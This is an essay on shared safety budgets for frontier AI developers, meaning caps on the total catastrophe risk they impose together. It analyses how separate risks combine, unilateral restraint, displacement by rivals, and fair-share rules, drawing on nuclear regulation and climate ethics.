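# Unilateral restraint by frontier AI developers under a shared safety budget

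## What a shared safety budget is

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the world's most capable AI systems. They compete for customers and the commercial lead, but a sufficiently capable system from any of them might permanently escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, and the harm would reach far beyond the company that trained it. Gan's economic model of this contest, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), attributes the speed of the race partly to the fact that each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard its speed adds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in which companies sacrifice safety for the next product. The companies have their own safety policies but no common limit on the total danger they create.

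A shared safety budget would be such a limit. It is an upper limit on the total risk of catastrophe that all frontier developers together may impose in a given period, where a frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anyone who wanted to write one down would have to name a harm, a period and a number: for example, a chance of no more than 1 percent in any year that people irreversibly lose control of an AI system. (That figure is only an illustration.) If developers 1 to *n* impose risks *r*₁ to *r*ₙ over the period, and the risks simply add, which is roughly right while they are small, then a budget *B* requires

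*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *B*.

A simple invented case illustrates most of the other terms in the debate. Three developers share a safety budget of 3 percent a year, and each imposes a risk of 2 percent, so the total is about 6 percent. A fair share is the part of the limit, or of the effort to keep to it, that falls to one party if everyone complies. Under an equal split, each developer's fair share is 1 percent. Now one developer cuts its risk from 2 percent to 1 percent with no promise from the other two. This is unilateral restraint, which means holding back training, computing power or deployment without an agreement that rivals will do the same. The developer has kept to its fair share, but the total is still 5 percent. If it also cuts the remaining 1 percent, it is taking up the slack, which means doing more than its fair share because others do less than theirs. The total is then 4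 percent, which is still over the budget.

The rivals may also react to the first cut. If they add 0.4 of a point between them, the displacement is 0.4, because they have added back two fifths of the risk that the developer removed. The developer might also announce from the start that it will hold back only while its rivals' conduct meets some test. Its restraint is then conditional, meaning that whether it starts or continues depends on what rivals do.

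### Where the idea comes from

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, the philosopher Toby Ord called for "a strict risk budget over our entire future" (quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*). Successive generations would parcel out this budget like a non-renewable resource. Ord calculates that if existential risk (the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential) stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk were instead a tenth lower than the last (1 percent, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on), the risks would add up to only 10 percent over all time, and the chance of surviving every century would be just over 90 percent.

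This is a budget in the full sense, because the total is fixed and whatever one party uses is unavailable to the rest. But Ord's parties are generations, and his total covers existential risk from every source. In the passage, he does not discuss dividing a limit among companies operating at the same time.

In AI risk management, "budget" has a narrower meaning. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at SaferAI, starts from a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed, preferably stated as probability times severity per unit of time. It suggests that a developer can treat this tolerance as a budget and "spend" it. For example, a company that wants to improve its models' coding ability might allot more of the budget to the cyberattacks that such models could assist. The company then translates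 each part of the budget into two measurable thresholds, one for how capable the model is and a matching one for how good the safeguards must be. In the paper's fictional example, once a model solves 60 percent of a certain set of hacking tasks, the company must hold its security at a stated level to keep the yearly chance of 500 million dollars in damage below 1 percent. If the company cannot reach the required safeguards, it must pause development.

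*CENTRY* (2026), a statistical method for tracking AI risk, instead splits an organisation's budget by component, with separate allowances for datasets, hardware and models. The system's risk must stay below the sum of the three allowances. The organisation must first check that the law permits the intended use, so a prohibited system is not allowed even if its risk is within budget.

Both works account for risk within one organisation. Yet Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, which has to cover all developers together. If five developers each create as much risk as society will accept, society has taken on roughly five times what it agreed to. Campos and colleagues also think that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and they point to aviation,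 where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aviation is a good model for who should set the limit but a weaker one for what the limit should be, because a rate per flight hour lets the number of accidents grow with the number of flights, whereas a shared safety budget would fix the total.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a numerical proposal for frontier developers that also applies to each company separately. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes it as a cap on the existential risk that each company may incur per month, as judged by third-party assessors, with 1 percent as the example. A hazard of 1 percent a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year, which Gan converts into a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The group's worked example has three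 frontier companies. If all three were at the cap and their hazards added, the yearly probability would be about 30 percent. To turn this cap into a shared budget, a regulator would have to choose the total first and shrink each company's allowance as more companies reached the frontier.

### What a developer can hold back

A company can control risk only indirectly, by limiting the computing power it uses for training, the deployment of its existing models, or the pace at which its capabilities grow. These limits overlap, but the company gives up different things under each.

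Computing power, or compute, means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. A company that trains with less of it gets its next model later or gets a weaker one. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, describes a frontier training run as expensive, lengthy and heavily planned, and argues that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for such a run because it is too big to be the best way of serving customers. If so, a developer that shrinks its training runs is left with hardware that it cannot use as profitably. Gan instead assumes that the same chips can be used to serve customers, for capability research or for safety research, so compute freed from one use can go to another. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on how much customer demand a company is turning away. Belfield adds that companies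 regard the dates and compute of a training run as commercially sensitive, since rivals can infer release dates and cost structures from them, so a developer that wants others to see its restraint has to reveal sensitive information.

The delay may be shorter than one would guess. Gan's racing model covers a "takeoff period" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A company that cuts the share of compute it gives to capability research from 50 percent to 25 finishes in about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the company's stock of compute doubles every six months in the scenario, and research speed rises only with the square root of the compute used for it. Gan presents these assumptions as part of an illustrative scenario.

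Deployment can be public or internal. A company that holds back public deployment, which gives customers access, loses revenue. Gan estimates what customers would lose if a developer first put all its compute into safety research and then resumed development. In the version with the smallest loss, the safety phase lasts seven and a half months, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years' services. In a more cautious version, they lose 13 percent and receive nothing for the first two years. The percentages stay low because compute and model quality grow so fast in the scenario that most of the five years' value comes late. The calculation also assumes that compute grows on schedule whatever the company earns, so it leaves out how a developer would pay for its chips during two years without customers.

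Internal deployment means that a company's own staff, or its own automated research systems, use a model that outsiders may never see. Restricting internal deployment slows research, because AI models now help to build their successors. One of the AI Futures Project's options would require a company to do its AI research with models that are some months old, nine in the example. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. The distinction between internal and external deployment matters for any budget, because a developer that postpones a launch while its researchers keep using the model has prevented misuse by outsiders for now but has done little about loss of control inside the company.

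Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A company can do this and keep its customers. Under another of the AI Futures Project's options, at least 70 percent of compute would go to customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The developer risks its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer in capability. In Gan's racing model, each extra month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize by about 1.08. Gan derived that number, which nobody has measured, by working out how strong the contest would have to be for companies to put half their compute into capability research.

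In Gan's account, slowing down reduces risk by giving safety research more time to lower the danger of every later model. Without that research, spreading the same capability gains over more months would bring the same dangers from each new step and longer exposure to each existing model. The main unknown in the calculation is how productive safety research is.

### Thresholds for each company, and no total

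Developers made their best-known promise to stay within limits at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions, and to seek input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. If no precaution could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

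*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, allows a company to define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A signatory can therefore comply without stating a probability, and thresholds of such different kinds cannot be added up. No clause addresses the companies' combined risk.

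The next day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, for instance by helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. These thresholds would be the same for every company, but they would not limit how many companies may come close to them at once.

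More recent work points to the same gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which reviews companies' safety practices, found that the leading developers' frameworks had become fuller but still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. Some frameworks also measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, and their baseline is a world where rivals' models are already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that these companies may weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, on the reasoning that total risk would hardly change. GovAI disputes this reasoning. Even if it were sound, total risk could far exceed a shared budget while every company truthfully reported that its own latest addition was small. *Open Problems in Frontier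 AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to assess risk in a way that captures its accumulation across the whole field.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, committing themselves to safety controls and audits. Gan observes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. No government, international body or industry group has set a limit on the total risk that frontier developers may impose together.

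A developer that accepts the idea of a shared budget must therefore work out what it owes, and there are five main answers. On the fair-share view, which has a long history in the debate over carbon budgets, it must stay within its share of the limit but need do no more. Others hold that it must use less than its own share when rivals exceed theirs. Some would have it stop outright, whatever anyone else does. Defenders of staying at the frontier reply that a developer should hold back only if its rivals do too. Advocates of conditional restraint want it to hold back first, for a limited time and on stated terms, and then decide its next step based on who follows.

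## How the risks of separate developers add up

If three developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is slightly less than 6 percent. Simple addition counts twice any case in which two developers would both have caused one. The way to get the exact figure is to work out the chance that nothing goes wrong. Developer 1, with risk *p*₁, gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*₁, and the same holds for the others. If the risks are independent, meaning that knowing what happened at one company would not help anyone predict what happens at another, these probabilities multiply, so

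total = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

For the three developers, each with a 2 percent risk, the exact total is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.88 percent, slightly less than the sum of 6 percent. The gap grows with the risks. For Gan's three companies, each capped at a risk of 1 percent a month, adding the yearly risks would give about 34 percent, while the exact total is about 30 percent.

In an invented example, five developers share a limit of 1 percent a year. If they divide it equally, which is only one of several possible rules, each developer's share is about 0.2 percent.

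| Yearly risk of each developer | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| All five at 0.2% | 1.00% |
| All five at 0.5% | 2.48% |
| Four at 0.5%, the fifth at 0.2% | 2.18% |
| Four at 0.5%, the fifth at zero | 1.99% |

The fifth developer cannot bring the total under the limit by itself, even by stopping, because the other four would still have to halve their risk to 0.25 percent each. But it can lower the total by 0.29 percentage points if it cuts its risk from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent, or by 0.49 points if it stops. In general, when a developer stops, the total falls by that developer's own risk multiplied by the chance that no other developer causes a catastrophe, which here is 98 percent.

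### When the risks are not independent

Suppose all five companies use the same training method and safety test, and the method fails in the same circumstances at each company. Either all five cause a catastrophe or none does, so if each has a 0.5 percent risk, the total is also 0.5 percent. A single developer that stops does not reduce this total, because the other four would still cause the catastrophe in those circumstances. At the opposite extreme, no two developers could fail in the same year, and the total would be 2.5 percent. The total for independent risks, 2.48 percent, is close to that maximum. Assuming independence therefore gives a cautious estimate of the total but an optimistic estimate of how much one developer's restraint would reduce it.

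Correlated mistakes in risk estimates are more dangerous than correlated accidents. If five companies trust the same flawed test, and each estimates its risk at 0.5 percent when it is really 2 percent, the true total risk is 9.6 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, some of the estimates would probably be too high and offset part of the error.

Competition also breaks independence, because one company's risk depends on what the others do. A company that sees a rival gaining on it may shorten its safety tests. The formula still gives the right total for any five independent risks, but changing one company's risk may change the other four.

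### A limit on each reactor and the risk of the fleet

When a regulator limits each party separately, the total depends on how many parties there are. Nuclear power offers a real case with published numbers. In June 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, as Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, recounts in a memo to the commissioners. The NRC counted 94 reactors in operation in its review of 2025, and the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear explained* has the same number for March 2026. (The NRC's inspection programme covers 95, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, because it includes the Palisades plant in Michigan. Palisades was still in cold shutdown at the end of November 2026, according to World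 Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).)

If all 94 reactors ran exactly at the benchmark and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one core-damage accident in the country each year would be 1 − 0.9999⁹⁴, or about 0.94 percent. Over 30 years it would be about 25 percent, even though every operator met the benchmark every year. With twice as many reactors, the yearly chance would almost double.

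The benchmark has limited legal force. Callan explains that the Commission originally meant it for judging regulations and other general questions, not for decisions about particular plants, although by 1997 the staff were proposing to use it when examining changes to individual plants' licences. The NRC's staff later reported that in June 2000 the Commission declined to make preventing severe core damage a formal safety goal. Core damage also does not necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant, since the containment may hold. For a large early release of radioactive material, the staff proposed a figure ten times lower, 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which would allow about a 0.09 percent chance of such a release each year across 94 reactors.

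The NRC has a goal that concerns society as a whole, but Callan notes that in practice the staff compare it with the risk to an individual. Commissioner Bernthal raised a concern about this in 1986. A new plant a thousand miles away barely changes the risk to someone who lives near an existing one, so the NRC could approve any number of reactors without this measure getting worse. Using this measure is defensible for accidents whose worst effects stay near the plant, but it would make little sense for AI, where the same people are exposed to every developer's worst accident. If ten developers each kept to a risk of 0.2 percent, everyone would face a total risk of 1.98 percent, almost twice the limit in the example with five.

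### Tipping points and chosen limits

People choose the limit of a shared safety budget, such as 1 percent, and nothing physical happens when the total risk goes from 0.99 percent to 1.01 percent. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) describes a fishing lake that does have a physical limit. The fish can replace their losses up to a certain catch, but the population crashes if the villagers take more.

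Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the lake can bear a catch of 100 fish and that five boats take 50 each. If one boat cuts its catch to 20, the total is still 220 and the fish still die out, so its crew have given up 30 fish for nothing. When the limit is a chosen probability of catastrophe, a cut helps even if the total stays above the limit. If the fifth developer lowers its risk from 0.5 percent to 0.2, the chance of a catastrophe that year falls from 2.48 percent to 2.18, whether the limit is 2 percent, 3 percent, or not set at all. For a catastrophe that killed a billion people, the cut would prevent almost three million deaths a year in expectation.

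So a developer's restraint can still be useful when the industry has already exceeded the budget. More caution also has value once the industry is back within the budget, since a total of 0.9 percent is still a 0.9 percent chance of disaster.

AI development may well have tipping points, such as a level of capability at which a system could evade its developer's control. But nobody knows where that level is, and uncertainty about a tipping point restores much of the value of small cuts. If the villagers know only that the lake's limit is somewhere between 100 and 300 fish, with every number equally likely, then a catch of 250 has a 75 percent chance of causing a crash. If one boat gives up 30 fish, the catch falls to 220 and the chance of a crash falls to 60 percent. A developer's estimated risk should already include this uncertainty.

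A chosen limit on total risk could work like a tipping point if an institution attached a consequence to it. No regulator has such a rule, but if one halted all frontier training once the estimated total passed 1 percent, a small cut in risk that avoided the halt would matter a great deal, at least commercially.

### Whether one party's restraint is pointless

Most philosophical argument about whether restraint is pointless concerns climate change. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveys the moral principles that might oblige an individual to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and finds none he can defend. His example is someone who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. He allows that staying at home may be morally better, and that people may be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving in general, but he denies that the driver does anything wrong.

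*Climate change and individual responsibility* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2016) gives the example of a person who is badly hurt in a flood 35 years from now. We could hold one driver causally responsible only if we could say that the flood would not have happened without that driver's emissions. We cannot say this, because so many other people's emissions contributed to the flood.

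This step does not carry over well to AI developers. Emissions mix in the atmosphere, but if a company's system escapes its control and causes a catastrophe, investigators could in principle trace the harm to that company. The catastrophe would typically not have happened, or not when it did, if the company had never built the system. The climate argument fits better where all the companies contribute to the source of the danger, such as published research that anyone can misuse.

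Kagan disputes the claim that one person's act makes no difference when thousands of others act too. He starts from cases like the lake, where one act triggers the harm, the others have no effect, and nobody knows which act is the trigger. If *n* people act, the total harm is *B* and the total benefit is *g*, then each person has a 1 in *n* chance of triggering the harm. The expected harm of one act is *B*/*n* and its benefit is *g*/*n*, so if the group's acts together do more harm than good, each act also does so in expectation. His main illustration is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so buying one chicken causes, in expectation, the suffering of one chicken.

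Kagan's argument assumes that the chance of triggering the harm is near the average. Budolfson (2018) challenges this assumption in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) summarises one of his points: a buyer may know enough about the slack in a supply chain to be confident that the next order is far from being triggered.

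Kagan regards another kind of case as harder. A thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine, and each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to feel. If only pain matters, flipping one switch seems to harm nobody, yet flipping all thousand causes agony. Kagan answers that at some point a switch must change what the victim feels. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that he had reached this conclusion too quickly, because harms like pain may have no sharp boundaries. Her *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* applies the same idea to sea level, which one person's act may raise by a trillionth of a metre without making the damage any worse.

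This dispute is still open. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan's side, arguing that either many contributions each do a little harm or a few do a lot, and that the expected harm is about the same either way. Gunnemyr, in *Making a vague difference*, criticizes two versions of Kagan's argument. One version relies on the doubtful assumption that if a victim cannot tell the first level of current from the second, or the second from the third, he cannot tell the first from the third either.

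The dispute hardly matters for frontier developers, because it arises when a harm comes in degrees and each contribution is too small to notice. Permanently losing control of an AI system is closer to an event that either happens or doesn't, and in the invented example each of the five developers accounts for a fifth of the risk. By comparison, one person in a high-emitting country accounts for roughly one two-billionth of humanity's annual carbon dioxide emissions.

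An objection in Nefsky's later chapter is more relevant to AI. It starts from Budolfson's argument that even if one car journey takes the atmosphere past some harmful threshold, the journey makes no difference, because other drivers would have crossed the same threshold an imperceptible moment later. People similarly argue that if one AI company does not build a dangerous system, another will.

With five developers, one developer's restraint delays the crossing of the threshold by months rather than a moment. The delay is useful if people make good use of it. Safety researchers may make enough progress for a rival to cross more safily, or governments may agree on binding rules that stop it from crossing at all. Nefsky concedes a similar exception for climate. If global emissions happened to peak exactly at a harmful threshold, forgoing a single journey could prevent the threshold from ever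 being crossed. She thinks this coincidence is highly unlikely. Preventing a crossing would take much less luck with five developers, because binding rules would only have to arrive during the months of delay.

The other half of Nefsky's objection applies almost fully to developers. She imagines Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, and Ms. Green, who lives frugally but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. In the example, one of Green's trips produces the same emissions as one of Lavish's, and a similar benefit. By an argument from expected harm, then, either both trips are wrong or neither is. This seems mistaken to Nefsky, because Green is surely allowed her hike.

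A developer that cuts its risk from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent lowers the total by about the same amount with each tenth of a point it removes. A developer already at 0.2 percent would lower the total at about the same rate by stopping development entirely. So if expected harm alone makes risk above 0.2 percent wrong, it counts just as heavily against each tenth of a point below that level. A developer could reply that the last work it would give up is the most valuable. That may be true, but it is an argument about benefits and would not show that 0.2 percent is the right limit. Anyone who thinks a developer has to keep only to its share needs a reason based on fairness, because adding up the risks does not provide one.

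Kagan would also reject treating a developer's share of the total as the difference it makes. In his counterexample, five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. By the method of shares, each has saved five, so the fifth rescuer could justify staying with the group rather than leaving to save someone else who will otherwise die. But the fifth rescuer's presence saved nobody, and leaving would have saved one more life. The same mistake can lead a developer to overestimate the benefit of stopping. A company responsible for a fifth of the risk does not remove a fifth of the risk by stopping if its rivals respond by taking more.

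### Displacement

Restraint would be pointless if everyone else were certain to bring about the harm whatever one did. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) describes this situation, in which it is sensible for a moral theory to permit a person not to bother, and the fault lies with the others. But four rivals that each carry a 0.5 percent risk make a catastrophe only about 2 percent likely, and in the other 98 percent of cases the fifth developer determines whether one happens. The objection that rivals will go on anyway is therefore weak, at least when the risks are independent. A much stronger objection is that rivals will do more because one developer has stopped.

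Displacement, the fraction of the removed risk that rivals add back, measures how far this is true:

displacement = rise in rivals' risk caused by the restraint ÷ risk removed by the restraint.

Suppose the fifth developer cuts its risk from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent, a reduction of 0.3 percentage points. If each of the four rivals responds by raising its risk from 0.5 percent to 0.575 percent, together they add 4 × 0.075, or 0.3 percentage points. The displacement is 1, and the total risk is 2.48 percent both before and after, so the developer has made a sacrifice without making anyone safer.

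| Change in each rival's risk | Displacement | Approximate change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.3 points |
| +0.03 points | 0.4 | −0.18 points |
| +0.075 points | 1 | None |
| +0.1 points | 1.33 | +0.1 points |
| −0.05 points | −0.67 | −0.5 points |

If displacement is above 1, restraint makes the world more dangerous. If it is negative, rivals have followed the developer's example, and restraint achieves more than the developer could alone. One driver staying at home is unlikely to change how many other people drive. Nefsky mentions that it might influence a friend, but she thinks the chance of this making a difference to the climate is tiny. But five companies that compete for the same customers and staff watch each other closely, so displacement could be large in either direction. With so few developers, each one's restraint matters more, but rivals are also more likely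 to react to it.

Rivals can cancel a developer's cut with increases that are small for each of them. A rise from 0.5 percent to 0.575 is only 15 percent of a rival's own risk, and outsiders would struggle to detect it in any estimate they could make. Even if they did, they would have to work out what caused it. If the four rivals had planned to go to 0.575 percent anyway, the displacement is zero and the restraint has had its full effect, although an observer would see the same total of 2.48 percent before and after.

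## The fair-share view: dividing the limit among developers

On the fair-share view, a developer that keeps to its part of the shared safety budget has done its duty, even if cutting its risk further would make everyone slightly safer. If every developer complies, the total stays within the limit and nobody has to make up for a rival's excess. A company can probably keep to its share and still have a product to sell. But defenders of the view need to explain why a share binds anyone and provide a rule for setting its size.

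### Fair play

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave what is still the standard reason. When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict them all, those who have kept the rules have a right to expect the same of anyone who has benefited. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play and in 1964 added conditions. The scheme must be just and benefit its members, its benefits must depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, and the duty falls only on people who have accepted those benefits. Simmons examines these conditions one at a time in *Justification and Legitimacy*.

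Simmons sees no need for the condition about nearly everyone's cooperation. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to protect the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members watered. A household that waters anyway does no damage, but it takes advantage of neighbours who keep the rule. On the fair-share view, then, a developer can act unfairly even when the risks add up to less than the limit. Suppose five developers have agreed to split the 1 percent equally, at 0.2 percent each, and four of them have cut their risk to 0.1 percent each. The fifth could run a risk of 0.5 percent and the total would be only 0.9 percent. On Simmons's reasoning, it would still be acting unfairly, because it would be using room that the others made by holding back.

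Critics of fair play object that it can impose obligations on people for benefits they never asked for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts Robert Nozick's example of neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to run it. You have enjoyed the odd programme but never agreed to take part. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to take your turn. Simmons distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it, and thinks only acceptance creates an obligation. He applies this distinction to goods that nobody can refuse, such as national defence.

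Nobody can refuse protection from an AI catastrophe. If four developers hold back, the fifth is safer too. The political philosopher George Klosko, the leading defender of fair play, argues that such a good can still create a debt if it is worth the effort, anyone can be presumed to want it, and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly. Nozick's radio programmes fail this test because they are worth so little. Avoiding a catastrophe passes easily, so Klosko's version suits AI better than Simmons's does.

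Simmons replies that Klosko is no longer arguing from fairness and is relying on an unstated moral duty to help supply essential goods. The dispute matters a lot for a developer because a duty of fairness ends once the developer has done its share, while a duty to help supply an essential good has no such natural end, since the good may still be missing.

A more basic limitation is that fair play applies only once a scheme is running. The Seoul commitments are the closest thing to such a scheme, but each signatory sets its own thresholds, so there is no common burden to divide. Hart's principle covers what a developer owes after others have started to hold back under shared rules, so it offers very little guidance to a developer considering going first.

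It also doesn't give the first mover much of a claim on the other developers. In 2023, after thousands of researchers and executives had called for a six-month pause in training, the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued that companies which paused voluntarily would let the others free-ride, gaining ground in the race and later sharing in the benefits of safer AI. He concluded that only enforceable regulation would solve the problem. He may well be right about the incentives, but a rival that never joined the pause could give Nozick's answer that an unrequested favour creates no obligation to repay it.

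### Shares of the carbon budget

Climate ethicists have also had to work without a scheme for assigning shares. Billions of people use up the atmosphere's limited room for carbon dioxide, and no institution has set how much each of them may emit.

They do have a number for the total. The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit before warming reaches a given temperature. For 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts it at 150 billion tonnes. The same researchers project emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, so the budget would last less than four years at that rate. The United Nations declared in September that the world will miss the 1.5°C target within years, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026).

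Even this budget is uncertain. The IGCC, a yearly scientific update on the state of the climate, estimated 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. By November, when the Global Carbon Budget published its figure, the world had emitted most of another year's carbon dioxide, which would leave a little over 90 billion tonnes of the IGCC's estimate. The two estimates therefore differ by about 60 billion tonnes, well over a year of global emissions, even though climate scientists are dividing up a physical quantity that they have measured for decades.

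If the world's roughly 8.3 billion people split 150 billion tonnes equally, each would get about 18 tonnes to last indefinitely. Someone who emits twice the world average would use that up in less than two years.

The philosopher Christian Baatz thinks that shares like this can bind individuals even though no institution has assigned them. He argues in *Climate Change and Individual Duties to Reduce GHG Emissions* (2014) that whether you ought to cut your emissions depends on whether you exceed your fair share of emission rights. You can then wrong other people by taking too much of something limited, even if nobody can trace a particular flood to your car. He acknowledges that people in rich countries depend on roads, heating and power grids they did not choose, and asks them to cut as far as one can reasonably demand. In one of eight replies to the article, Raymond Anthony objected that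 Baatz underrates the systemic corruption behind climate change and that justice requires collective action. Baatz (2016) replied to his critics and defended the individual duty.

A fair share also supplies the stopping point that reasoning from expected harm lacks. You may drive until you have used your allowance.

Other writers reject the idea that anyone has an allowance of harm. In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome estimates that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country will deprive others of about six months of healthy life. He considers this harm an injustice, so he thinks each of us should bring our net emissions to zero, if necessary by paying for offsets. A developer that followed Broome would have to cancel all the risk it adds, perhaps by funding safety work that makes its rivals' systems less dangerous. Carbon offsets can be counted in tonnes,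 but offsetting risk would require an estimate of how much a piece of research had lowered someone else's chance of a disaster. I doubt that any outside auditor would sign such an estimate today.

Baylor Johnson took the opposite view in 2003, arguing that without a collective agreement, individuals have a duty to work towards one but no duty to cut their own emissions. Applied to AI, this would let a company train at full speed while it lobbied for binding limits. That conclusion is convenient for the company, and it would seem odd to anyone who suspected that the lobbying took little effort.

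In a 1993 article, Henry Shue distinguished subsistence emissions, which people cannot avoid if they are to eat and keep warm, from luxury emissions, such as those of a sports car. He argued that it would be unfair to make poor people give up necessities so that rich people could keep their luxuries. In his view, everyone is entitled to a minimum amount of emissions, and cuts should start with luxuries.

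In *Just Emissions*, Caney argues that we should not distribute the right to emit in isolation from everything else people have. Emissions matter to people only as a means to things like warmth, food and transport, so someone with plenty of solar power needs fewer emission rights than someone without it. On this view, which philosophers call integrationism, equal emissions per person have no special standing. In *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, McLaughlin defends equal shares against integrationism, partly because they can express an account of historical responsibility. We can compare past emissions with an equal share to see who has taken too much and by how much.

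For frontier developers, I find Caney's side of this more persuasive. Equal shares of the atmosphere at least reflect the equal standing of the people who receive them, but companies have no such standing, so what matters is how the dangers and benefits of AI fall on people. McLaughlin's point still matters in practice, because without some standard no one can say which developer has used more than its share.

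### Who gains under each rule

Climate negotiators have not agreed on how to measure a fair share either. The IGSD (2023), an environmental policy institute, notes that international environmental law has no single accepted definition of the term. Studies use several principles of equity, including responsibility and equality. The Climate Action Tracker, a research project, gives a range of fair shares for each of 42 countries instead of a single figure.

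A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the rule for dividing the limit. Five developers, A to E, hold 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the computing power. For simplicity, each developer's risk is proportional to its compute, and the risks are additive. Whether compute is a good measure of risk is a separate problem. The limit on total risk is 1 percent, which is what the five imposed last year. This year they plan to train stronger models, and if none of them holds back, the total will be 2.5 percent.

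| Developer (share of compute) | Risk this year without a limit | Equal shares | Shares by past use | Shares by ability to bear the cost | Shares by past contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (40%) | 1.00% | 0.20% | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0 |
| B (30%) | 0.75% | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| C (15%) | 0.375% | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.175% | 0.25% |
| D (10%) | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
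| E (5%) | 0.125% | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.125% | 0.35% |

Relative to the size of its business, A fares worse under equal shares than under any other rule except the last. It must cut its planned risk by 80 percent, while E could increase its own by more than half. A could also get a larger share by splitting into two companies. There would then be six developers, and A's two halves would have 0.33 percent between them. Equal shares per person do not have this problem, because a person cannot split in two.

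Division by past use, which climate negotiators call grandfathering, gives each party the same proportion of the limit as it had of last year's total. Every developer cuts its planned risk by 60 percent, and A keeps eight times as much as E. The usual defence is that companies signed contracts and bought chips in good faith, and that a uniform cut disrupts their plans the least. But the rule rewards whoever took the most risk before the limit came in. If A had imposed 0.20 percent last year instead of 0.40, the total would have been 0.80 percent, A's proportion a quarter, and its share this year 0.25 percent instead of 0.40. A developer that expects grandfathering therefore has a reason not to restrain itself early, which makes this a particularly bad rule to combine with unilateral restraint.

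Under the third rule, developers that are more able to cut must cut more. The result depends on how we define ability. If ability is proportional to compute, each developer's cut is also proportional to its compute, which is grandfathering again. In the table I instead exempt each developer's first 5 percentage points of compute, much as an income tax exempts a basic allowance. That leaves 35, 25, 10, 5 and 0 points, and the developers divide the necessary cut of 1.5 percentage points in that proportion. A cuts 0.70 of a point and E cuts nothing. Profit or cash might be a better measure of ability, because a company can own many chips that it bought with borrowed money.

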